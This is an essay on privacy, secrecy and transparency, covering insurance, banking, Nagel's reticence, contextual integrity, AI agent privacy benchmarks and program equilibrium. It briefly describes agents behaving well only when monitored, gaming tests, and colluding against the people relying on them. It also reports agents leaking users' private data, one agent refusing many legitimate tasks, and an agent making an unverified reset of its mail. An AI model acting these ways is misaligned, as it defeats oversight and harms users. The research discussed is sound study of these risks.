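### What genetic tests do to insurance

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins in middle age and leaves people needing care for years. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. A test has been available since 1993, and almost everyone who tests positive will develop the disease unless they die of something else first.

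Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Adverse Selection*, studied about 1,000 people who had a parent with Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when the study began. About 25% of them owned long-term care insurance, compared with 10% of the general population. Among those who later tested positive for the mutation, close to 50% owned a policy. A typical policy returned almost $4 per dollar of premium to a carrier, compared with 82 cents to an ordinary customer, so carriers had good reason to buy. Insurers seldom found out who carried the mutation, because their application forms did not ask about genetic risk or family history.

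Only 91 people in the study took the test. Oster and colleagues had to infer their results, and could do so for 67 of them. The size of the effect among carriers is therefore uncertain, but the difference between those who tested positive and those who tested negative was statistically significant.

In Oster and colleagues' model, an insurer sells to everyone until about 3% of people know that they are at very high risk, and after that sells only to the high-risk group. Below 3%, customers as a whole are better off if test results stay private. Above it, telling insurers would help people at low risk without hurting the others, who would already be paying the high-risk price. At the time, Oster and colleagues estimated that even if everyone took the relevant tests, only about 0.1% of people would be in that group.

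Newer tests help predict common diseases by adding up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, used data on nearly 500,000 people in the UK to study insurance that pays a lump sum when someone falls seriously ill. One example is a policy that pays a man $100,000 if he develops prostate cancer by 65. Among men who look alike to an insurer, the average risk is about 5.2%, so the policy would cost about $5,200 before expenses. Under the more cautious of two forecasts for future tests, the policy would be worth $400 to men near the bottom of the range, who would know their risk was 0.4%, and $16,500 to men near the top, who would know theirs was 16.5%.

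Azevedo and colleagues found that adverse selection would be noticeable if everyone knew their current scores, and "potentially crippling" if everyone knew the scores the researchers expect to be available in future. These are projections, since few people know their scores today and the market is still growing.

A carrier of the Huntington's gene is almost certain to need care, so an insurer that knew the test result would charge nearly the full cost of that care. People with an affected parent can better share this risk before the test, when their chance of carrying the gene is still 50%. In 1994 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that people insure themselves against a bad result before they take a genetic test.

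### What insurers may ask

The main American law on the subject, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008, bars health insurers from requesting or using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *GINA patient resource* (2020), these protections do not extend to life, long-term care or disability insurance, though states can provide broader protection.

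California did so on 30 September 2026. Under its *AB 1798* (2026), life and disability insurers may not ask whether applicants or their relatives have taken a genetic test, or use the results against them. With an applicant's consent, an insurer may use a result from the medical record to rule out a problem that the record suggests. Insurers also may not consider a person's decisions about testing, so they cannot penalise applicants who keep their results to themselves. They may still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed. The law does not mention long-term care insurance, the product in the Huntington's study.

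Another legal gap affects blood tests that measure proteins, which can detect signs of Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms but are not genetic tests. In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), the bioethicist Emily Largent explains that GINA does not cover them and that disability law generally presumes symptoms. People who test positive but are still well therefore have the least protection. Illinois will add such results to its genetic privacy law on 1 January 2027, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*.

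Australia's ban on the use of genetic results in life insurance took effect on 8 October 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Protecting genetic information is no joke*, 2026). The Australian Human Rights Commission, in *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance*, welcomed the ban because it removes a strong reason to avoid tests that could protect people's health. Against this benefit is the risk of adverse selection, which grows as more people take tests. Azevedo and colleagues note that the UK, the Netherlands and Sweden generally ban the use of genetic information but allow it for very large policies or certain disorders. These exceptions limit how much a customer can gain from knowing something the insurer doesn't.

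### Banks that keep their loans secret

People accept a bank deposit as payment without asking what the bank has done with the money. *Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton, Holmström and Ordoñez, 2017) argues that they can do this partly because banks keep the details of their loans secret.

Suppose a bank's loans will be worth either 140 or 60 next year, with equal probability. A depositor needs her money now, so the bank pays her with money from a newcomer, who takes over her claim on the loans. If nobody knows how the loans will turn out, and the newcomer cares only about the average, he will pay 100. If everyone can see that the loans are bad, he will pay only 60. Secrecy lets the depositor count on 100 because the newcomer, who can wait, takes on the risk.

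The newcomer may still want to investigate, because secretly finding out that the loans were bad would save him from losing 40, which is worth 20 to him on average. When an investigation costs 10, the bank can discourage it by selling him, for 80, a smaller claim that pays 60 if the loans are bad and 100 if they are good. The first depositor then gets only 80 now, but she can count on it. If investigating were free, she could count on at most 60. Agents that could read a bank's loan records cheaply would therefore make deposits less useful as money, even if every bank were honest.

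Secrecy also protects failing banks. The example assumes that nobody knows how the loans will turn out, but the managers often have some idea. If they know the loans are bad and still take 100 from the newcomer, they are taking advantage of his ignorance, like the sellers of bad cars in Akerlof's paper. Secrecy can also spread a panic, since depositors who hear that one bank in ten is failing, but not which one, may withdraw their money from all ten.

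Deposit insurance offers a way around this. If a government guarantees deposits, customers have no reason to investigate the bank, and supervisors can inspect its loans without making deposits less useful. But guarantees usually have an upper limit, and they weaken depositors' incentive to avoid reckless banks. The case for opacity is therefore strongest for large, uninsured deposits, where hidden losses can also do the most damage.

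### Choosing rules before choosing sides

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people agree more easily on a constitution than on ordinary laws, because they cannot predict whom its rules will favour over many years. They were describing uncertainty that real people have. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used a thought experiment about fairness in which people are completely ignorant of their own position. He asked what principles they would choose behind this "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life.

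Suppose two parties are choosing how to draw electoral districts. A neutral rule would give the winner of the next election 60 seats and the loser 40. Letting the winner draw the map would give the winner 80 and the loser 20. If each party's satisfaction is the square root of its seats, both prefer the neutral rule when the election looks even. But a party that puts its chance of winning above about 61% prefers to let the winner draw the map, so a fairly modest lead in the polls is enough to prevent agreement.

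Delaying when a rule takes effect can restore some of the uncertainty. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election, so members vote on it without knowing whether they will still be in office to receive it.

Uncertainty about who will lose protects only people whose own position is uncertain. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 could not know who would hold power in fifty years, but they knew which states were large and which depended on slavery, and they bargained over both. Similarly, a group that expects to be a permanent minority gets little protection from other people's uncertainty about which of them will govern.

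The same reasoning applies to compulsory insurance. In the earlier example, making everyone buy full cover for 30 would leave each person with 70. People who know they are at low risk would object, since they value going uninsured at 81. But someone with an even chance of being at low or high risk would prefer compulsory cover to any of the arrangements in the table, because the best of those, in which insurers know each person's risk, is worth about 68.5 to them.

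### Forecasts and binding promises

Full transparency ends an insurance agreement only if the agents' combined knowledge reveals who will lose. Agents that can read everything about one another still cannot tell how a fair coin will land. But combining knowledge can reveal what no agent knew alone. If one agent knows where heavy rain will fall and another knows which farms drain badly, together they may be able to tell which farmer will lose a crop.

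An imperfect forecast weakens insurance but does not end it. Suppose Ann and Ben learn, before they make any agreement, which of them has a 90% chance of winning the 100. The favourite will no longer accept an even split, but both would accept a split that gives the favourite 90 and the other 10. Before they know who the favourite is, this arrangement is worth 40 to each of them, compared with 50 for an even split and 25 if the forecast were certain.

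They can avoid this loss by making a binding agreement before the forecast arrives. If agents learn to predict floods a month ahead, property owners will have to buy cover earlier than that. The agreement also has to last long enough. A one-year policy pays that year's medical bills, but if the insurer can raise the premium after a diagnosis, the patient still bears most of the cost of a long illness.

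The promise must also hold after the winner is known. If backing out costs less than 50, whoever wins the toss will back out. Ann and Ben could prevent this by instructing whoever pays the prize to send half to each of them, as long as neither can cancel the instruction alone. An agent's promise is worth less if its owner can rewrite the agent after seeing the result.

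## Privacy norms and behaviour under observation

Ann and Ben can safely learn who won the coin toss once they have agreed to share the money. But people need everyday privacy indefinitely, because they keep having thoughts about one another that would cause trouble if said aloud. In *Concealment and Exposure* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that civilised life depends on leaving many of these thoughts unspoken.

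### Leaving things unsaid

Nagel argues that people's inner lives are full of feelings they did not choose, and that the public space they share has room for only a few of them. Once someone voices contempt or desire, others have to respond to it. People with incompatible feelings can still work or eat together if they leave most of those feelings unspoken.

In one of his examples, a writer at a party meets someone who has just published a harsh review of the writer's latest book. They talk about property prices or their travels instead of the review. If the writer brought it up, they would have to argue about it on the spot, and the other guests would have to take sides or pretend not to hear. The review is public, so the two mainly conceal how strongly they feel about it.

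Nagel does not count polite insincerity as deceit, because everybody knows the convention. A guest who thanks the host for a lovely evening misleads nobody, since hosts do not treat the phrase as a report on the evening. He compares a polite surface to clothing, which does not fool anyone about what is underneath. Carson argued similarly that a false statement in bargaining is a lie only if the speaker guarantees its truth. A reviewer would be deceiving a writer if he privately assured the writer that his book was excellent and the writer relied on that in planning the next one. The line is less clear for newcomers to a country, who may take "we must have lunch" for an invitation.

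### A dinner at which everyone can read minds

Suppose the writer and the reviewer go on to a dinner where everyone can read everyone else's mind. Everyone learns that the host finds one guest's stories tedious and that another guest is in love with the host's husband. The dinner could still continue, because the guests could agree not to mention what they read. The writer and the reviewer have already got through a party knowing about the review, and families in crowded houses learn to ignore what they overhear.

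They would find this harder than an ordinary silence, because they could also read one another's reactions. The storyteller is hurt to see that he is boring the host. She sees that he is hurt and feels guilty, and he sees her guilt. At an ordinary dinner, either could hide a reaction long enough to decide to ignore it. Nagel also holds that exposure is disabling even when nobody disapproves, so inviting only kind guests would not solve the problem.

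Mind readers might also mistake a passing thought for a settled opinion. A host may briefly wish that a guest he is very fond of would stop talking. But full transparency would reveal the fondness too, and people who had spent years reading such thoughts might give them little weight. Nagel's argument therefore seems strongest for people who have just lost their privacy. Those who had grown up without it might enjoy dinner together, though they would have no choice about what to share.

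If the host alone could read minds, and nobody else knew, the dinner would go ahead as usual. But she would be exploiting a convention that she relies on herself, since she would be unlikely to invite guests who could read her mind.

### When a flow of information is proper

Nagel explains why people need reticence, but he gives no general rule for which facts may go to whom. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of ethics and technology, proposed one in 2004. Her theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a study of AI agents, lists five things those norms cover: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition on which it is shared.

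Dividing facts into secret and public ones cannot capture privacy norms. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example that a patient may properly share medical data with a physician, but the data should not reach a bank's loan officer. In the first row of the table, Maria's doctor sends a test result to a heart specialist, and each later row changes one feature of that flow.

| What changes | What happens | Proper? |
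|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Maria's doctor sends her heart test result to a specialist, in confidence, for her treatment | Yes |
| Recipient | The doctor sends it to a loan officer at her bank | No |
| Sender | A cleaner who saw the result on a desk sends it to the specialist | No, even if the specialist already has it |
| Subject | The doctor sends her brother's result without asking him | No |
| Type of information | The doctor adds what Maria said about her marriage | Only if it matters for her treatment |
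| Condition | The doctor lets the specialist sell the result to a drug company | No |

If Maria chose to send the result to the bank herself, most people would see nothing wrong. They might object if the bank lent only to applicants who did so. Even without such a rule, once most healthy applicants volunteer their results, the bank may suspect that those who don't are unhealthy.

Existing norms can also be bad. A rule that violence at home is a private family matter protects abusers. Nissenbaum therefore presumes in favour of established norms, but accepts a new practice if it better serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values. As a result, people who disagree about what medicine or banking is for will disagree about which flows of information are proper.

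Full transparency would share every fact with everyone unconditionally. Privacy norms could then govern only what people mentioned and how they used what they knew. For example, a loan officer would know about an applicant's heart condition, and the law would have to stop the bank from charging her more because of it.

### Faults that privacy hides

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *The Right of Privacy* (1978) that people often want personal privacy to hide discreditable facts from those who deal with them, such as a criminal record from an employer. He compared them to sellers who conceal defects in their goods. He thought business secrets deserved more protection than personal ones, because secrecy rewards firms for producing useful information. If he was right, agents that could read one another would often prevent something close to fraud.

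Hiding discreditable facts can also harm people who have nothing to hide. New Jersey and New York City stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers there before and after the change. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Employers who could no longer ask about a criminal record had apparently used race to guess who had one.

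One reply is that much of what people keep private is not shameful. *The Value of Privacy* (Schneier on Security, 2006) argues that asking what the innocent have to hide wrongly assumes that "privacy is about hiding a wrong". A dinner guest who is in love with the host's husband, for example, has done nothing wrong but has good reason to keep quiet about it.

Posner's comparison with defective goods also works only when the hidden fact makes a deal worse for the other side. A tenant's religion does not make a lease worse for the landlord, even if the landlord would evict him for it. And when a fact does affect the deal, people may still prefer to share the cost, as they do when they buy insurance before taking a genetic test.

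Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is compatible with part of Posner's argument, since a lender who asks about an applicant's debts wants information that belongs in that setting. The two views would differ if the lender also asked about troubles in her marriage, on the grounds that divorced borrowers default more often. Posner's argument favours disclosing anything that predicts default, but under Nissenbaum's theory, we would have to consider whether a bank should learn what people confide at home.

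### Hidden opinions and unpopular governments

Privacy can also hide what people think of those in power. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when people, under social pressure, publicly express views they do not hold. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and earlier papers, he argued that this practice can keep an unpopular government in place.

Suppose nine out of ten citizens want the government gone, but most will protest only if enough others already are. One will protest alone. Two need at least two others, and the next six need three, four, five, six, seven and eight. The tenth supports the government. Only the first citizen protests, so the government appears to have 90% support. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She joins the first protester, and each new protester brings in the next until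 all nine are protesting.

Such a revolution is very hard to predict because nobody can see how many others must protest before each person will join. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East German respondents said the revolution had completely surprised them.

If the nine citizens could read one another, they would topple the government without any of them having to become braver. They would see that if they all protested together, each would be joined by eight others, which is enough for everyone. But if the government could read them too and acted first, it could stop the protest by arresting the one citizen who was willing to protest alone. The remaining eight would then have only seven others each, so the one who needs eight would stay at home, then the one who needs seven, and so on until nobody was left.

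A safer remedy is to publish how many people hold an opinion without revealing who they are. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women working outside the home, and most underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from about 23% to 32%. This remedy only partly answers Kuran's objection, because a government that punishes dissent may not allow such a survey about itself.

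His argument also limits how far Nagel's applies. The other party guests lose nothing important by not hearing about the review, but citizens who hide their opinion of the government deprive one another of a fact they need in order to act together.

### Curtains around a production line

Observation can change how people work as well as what they say. Ethan Bernstein, a researcher at Harvard, studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see the production lines across an open floor. Students who took jobs on the lines for his research found that workers used faster methods than the official one but hid them when managers came near. Explaining an improvement took time, and workers who broke the rules risked blame if something went wrong.

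For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein put curtains around four of 32 production lines, chosen at random, and followed all 32 for five months. Hiding the lines improved their performance by roughly 10–15%. Managers could still count each line's output, so the workers remained answerable for their results while they experimented with their methods. The workers could also see one another, which let them share what they learned.

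Four lines in one factory are a small sample. The workers might have responded partly to the novelty of the curtains, although that effect would probably have faded within five months. The gain depended on the workers knowing a better method than the official one. In a factory where the rules prevent accidents, curtains could hide dangerous shortcuts.

Managers who could read the workers' minds would discover the faster methods immediately. If the managers adopted those methods, the factory would no longer need the curtains, but if they punished the workers for breaking the rules, nobody would look for improvements.

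### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Publicity can change how a committee's members argue, as well as the cost of bribing them. For years, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members thought staff later erased the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee acknowledged that it still had transcripts and agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

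The official votes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee had hidden most of its members' disagreement. Ellen Meade (2005) found that under chairman Alan Greenspan, members dissented in about 7.5% of votes, but in discussions they disagreed over the short-term interest rate around 30% of the time. Meade and David Stasavage (2008) compared the discussions before and after the 1993 decision and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew the public would eventually read the transcripts.

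The economy also changed during the 1990s, so members may have had less to disagree about. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed this problem by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy, but newer members had more need to build a reputation. The researchers used software to sort the language of 149 meetings into 40 topics.

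After 1993, newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more data when the committee discussed economic conditions. But when it debated interest rates, they engaged less with their colleagues and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. Newer members also gained more influence over what others discussed later, which Hansen and colleagues take as a sign that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. However, this influence is only indirect evidence of better decisions.

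Concern for reputation can suppress useful opinions. Suppose leaving interest rates alone is right 60% of the time and raising them is right 40% of the time. Half of a committee's members are experts who always know which is right, while the rest have hunches that are right 65% of the time. A non-expert's hunch that rates should rise has a 55% chance of being correct, so the committee would benefit from hearing it.

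If everyone speaks honestly, experts call for a rate rise 40% of the time and weaker members do so 47% of the time. An audience that sees only their opinions will therefore put the chance that a member is an expert at 46% if the member calls for a rise and 53% if the member wants to leave rates alone. A weaker member who cares about looking expert then has a reason to suppress a hunch that rates should rise.

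That reason disappears if the audience waits to see who was right. The weaker member can then expect the audience to put the chance that he is an expert at 34% on average if he follows the hunch, compared with 27% if he says the opposite. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) had already made the general point that revealing what experts do can encourage them to conform, whereas revealing the consequences can improve their decisions.

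Members would also lose this reason to conform if the audience could read what each of them knows, because it would no longer have to infer their expertise from their opinions. Full transparency might therefore produce less of this conformity than published transcripts did.

### Shame, sanctions and careers

People may behave differently under observation because they are ashamed, fear punishment, or want to look competent. Transparency affects these motives differently, and an AI agent may not have any of them.

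| Setting | Likely main motive | What might affect an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with readable minds | Shame | Its user's embarrassment |
| Citizens under an unpopular government | Fear of sanctions | Its user's risk of arrest |
| Factory lines | Fear of blame, and a wish to avoid interruptions | Training that penalises departures from instructions |
| Federal Reserve committee | Career concerns | Users who choose agents by their visible record |

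There is no good evidence that agents feel shame. They may write as though they do, because they learned from human writing. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues use words such as "believed" and "refused" for agents but explain that these describe only observable behaviour.

An agent could still react to sanctions without fearing them. If its developer penalises it whenever a monitor detects it departing from instructions, the agent may learn in training to follow instructions only when it is likely to be monitored. It would then behave rather like the factory workers. A developer who could read the agent's plans directly would have less need to rely on how it behaves when observed.

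In many cases, though, an agent would conceal information only for its user's sake. If an agent arranges job interviews for someone, anyone who read its calendar could tell her current employer that she is looking for another job. To protect her, the agent must recognise which facts she would want to keep from whom, even when she has not told it.

### How well AI agents keep confidences

Agents often fail to make that distinction. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39% of the time. Research reviewed in *PrivacyFlow* found that models disclosed sensitive information even when they showed that they understood the privacy norm.

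*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of language models and agent software on 936 office tasks, using simulated email, calendars and similar applications. Each task included enough shareable information for the agent to complete it without revealing anything protected. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a job candidate. The agent found a background-check record among the files and included it, although the manager did not need it.

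Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, leaking something in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4%. Both completed at least 97% of the tasks. The software also affected the leak rate, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, an open-source alternative to Claude Code.

These rates do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to tempt agents into including too much, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. They also kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the rates.

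Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks when it attempted each one once, and leaked at least once on 46.0% when it attempted each one five times. If every attempt had carried an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, the second figure would have been about 86%. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks, which suggests that developers could find and fix many of them. But a user whose agent does the same job every week can still expect more leaks than a single test reveals.

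The agents protected obviously sensitive facts better than those whose sensitivity depends on the setting. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A filter can recognise a card number wherever it appears, but an agent sharing a hotel booking has to consider the recipient, because the same booking may be fine to send to a spouse and harmful to send to an employer.

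Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found a similar pattern among 15 agents. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send a colleague a list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. In 117 situations designed to provoke such mistakes, the average leakage rate was 67.9%.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused |
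|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

Some agents leaked less partly because they attempted fewer tasks. One leaked in only 18.8% of situations but refused to act in 41.9%. Refusing does not help a user who needs the message sent. Three simple safeguards that Goel and Gurevych tried worked better. They cut leaks among attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points, and the agents also completed more of the work.

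Other agents can influence what an agent reveals. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) gave 2,533 agents invented human owners and let them post on a simulated social network for 25 days. Replies leaked something about the agent's owner 12.8% of the time after a reply that leaked, and 1.6% of the time after one that didn't. The subject of the conversation may explain some of that difference, since more than 16% of posts and replies leaked in a forum for introductions, compared with under 2% in some technical forums.

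In a separate experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed agents in copies of the network, most of which contained extra posts that made sharing private details look normal. An instruction to keep such details private cut the number of leaking messages by 79% for GPT-5 but by only 20% for GPT-4o. The researchers treat their leakage figures as an upper bound, because an AI judge may have counted some harmless messages as leaks.

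An agent may also promise confidentiality without being able to provide it. In February 2026, a researcher working with Shapira and colleagues gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and Ash agreed to keep it secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool to do so. With her approval, it reset its local email account instead and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret had gone. This is a single case from a study that encouraged people to break the agents, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen.

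In most of these tests, nobody tried to get the information out of the agent. *Loyal Agents* argues that contextual norms and fixed privacy filters do not cover an opponent who looks for information to use against an agent's user.

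## Agreements between agents that can read each other

An opponent that can read an agent may use what it finds against the agent's user. But when two agents can read each other, each may also gain a reason to trust the other. Game theorists study this possibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
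|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | Each gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promises don't help, because a player who planned to defect would make the same promise.

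Reading does not help much if only A can do it. When A sees that B is about to cooperate, A still gains 2 by defecting. B cannot check A's plan, so it has no reason to risk cooperating.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a computer program that plays on their behalf and can read the other player's program first. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

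Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. Each player still moves only once, but that move now depends on the program the other player submitted.

This approach fails unless the two texts match exactly. If B's programmer renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they would otherwise have done the same thing. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

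Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run the opponent's code to find out what it would do. Such programs respond identically to any two opponents that behave the same way. But if two of them run each other, each run can start another, and they may never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without running the opponent, say, 1% of the time, and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it. When two of these programs play each other, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates without starting another, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects would average 1.04 against this one, compared with 3 for cooperating.

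### Why two suspicious programs cooperate

Another approach is for each program to read the other's code and try to prove what it will do. LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) showed that programs can cooperate this way without being near-identical. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a version with limited computing time. Their program, DUPOC, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too.

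Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This may be surprising, because each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, so they seem likely to wait for each other until the search runs out, and then defect. Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% of them guessed that the programs would defect.

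The two programs cooperate because a short proof that both will cooperate would make its own conclusion true. Each program would find the proof and therefore cooperate, as anyone can confirm by reading the code. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that applies here: if a system of logic can show that a claim would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the claim. Critch extended the theorem to proofs of limited length, so the proof that both programs cooperate exists, and both programs find it. They do not have to try every possible string of symbols, which would take far too long, because their programmers can tell them to check this proof first.

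Critch and colleagues suggest how two human organisations might do something similar. Each adopts a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Inspectors from each side examine the other's rules and staff, and both sides sign a document recording the findings and predicting that the organisations will cooperate. Anyone who reads the document can see that the prediction will come true, so both organisations cooperate. The document is not a contract and carries no penalty, so the arrangement works only if the policies are real.

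The same logic can also work against cooperation. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs each prove that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CUPOD's rule looks friendlier than DUPOC's. An organisation that gives others the benefit of the doubt might therefore want to change that policy before it lets them read its files.

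Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that DUPOC defects, because it finds no proof that CUPOD will cooperate, and that CUPOD cooperates, because it finds no proof that DUPOC will defect. With the payoffs above, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets nothing.

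### Stable agreements can be bad ones

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can make many other outcomes stable, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if everyone else tried to keep their payoff low. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Such results were already known for repeated games, where players can punish a cheat in the next round. Programs that read each other can punish cheating even in a game played only once.

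In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. Programs can therefore support an outcome in which each player gets 3, but mutual defection also remains stable. An agreement in which A always cooperates and B cooperates only half the time is stable too, and gives A an average of 1.5 and B an average of 4. If A submits a different program, B's program will defect and A will get at most 1. A would much prefer an equal agreement, but reading B's program does not let A insist on one.

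*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to agreements in which both players' actions depend on a shared random draw. In this model, players can also decline to commit and just play the original game. Lopsided agreements are still possible, because a player who declines may do worse.

In the game of chicken, being able to read the other driver's plans can be a handicap. Two drivers approach a bridge with room for one car. If both give way, each gets 3. If only one does, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither gives way, they crash and each loses 10. When plans are hidden and neither driver has an advantage, the stable pattern is for each to drive on about 15% of the time, and each gets about 2.7 on average.

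Suppose A submits a program that reads B's program and chooses the best reply, while B submits one that always drives on and reads nothing. A's program gives way, because that yields 1 and driving on would lose 10, and B gets 5. A is about 1.7 worse off for being able to read and adapt. Always driving on would have been much riskier for B against a driver who could not see that B had committed to it.

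A could instead submit a program that gives way only to programs that would give way to it, and drives on against all others. If B knows this before choosing a program, B has good reason not to submit one that always drives on. But if B has already committed to driving on, A's threat only causes a crash. Both therefore want to commit first, and if they commit at the same time without seeing each other's choice, they may each lose 10.

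Programs that adapt to each other may also have no consistent outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues solve the problem by requiring each advertisement to specify a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

### How much transparency is enough

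Agents may learn something about one another without reading everything. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that game theorists had done very little work on agents that are partly or fully transparent to others. One of their examples is a country whose spies discover that a rival is planning a trade embargo. The country might give in early or impose its own embargo first.

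Duclaux and colleagues modeled partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities for which of eight known programs it is facing, rather than its opponent's code. Each program also has a caution level. At a level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. Transparency runs from 0, where the probabilities give no information about the particular opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly.

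They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. The payoffs differed from those above but still formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. More transparency generally led to more cooperation, but the change was abrupt. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it.

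| Caution level | Lowest transparency at which full cooperation was stable |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

At low transparency, however, some populations cycled between programs without settling. The main results rest on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that eight short programs are very different from a language model. They chose the subject partly because AI agents that are supposed to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them.

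A more general theorem of theirs is that transparency adds nothing if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. The stable outcomes are then those of the original game. Suppose A tests B's agent with 100 questions and it cooperates every time. If the agent can recognise a test, B can have it cooperate on tests and defect when money is at stake. The value of transparency therefore depends on whether A can observe the part of the agent that determines its behaviour in the real interaction.

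### Who pays for the agreement

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is good for the two players but may be bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues give one example where it is bad for others and one where it isn't.

In the first example, each spouse in a divorce can be reasonable or aggressive, with payoffs like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's habits. A flexible lawyer is reasonable with another flexible lawyer and aggressive with everyone else. If the wife hires a flexible lawyer, the husband gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and only 1 by hiring a tough one. Both therefore hire flexible lawyers and settle. Their children probably benefit too, and the court has one fewer bitter case to hear.

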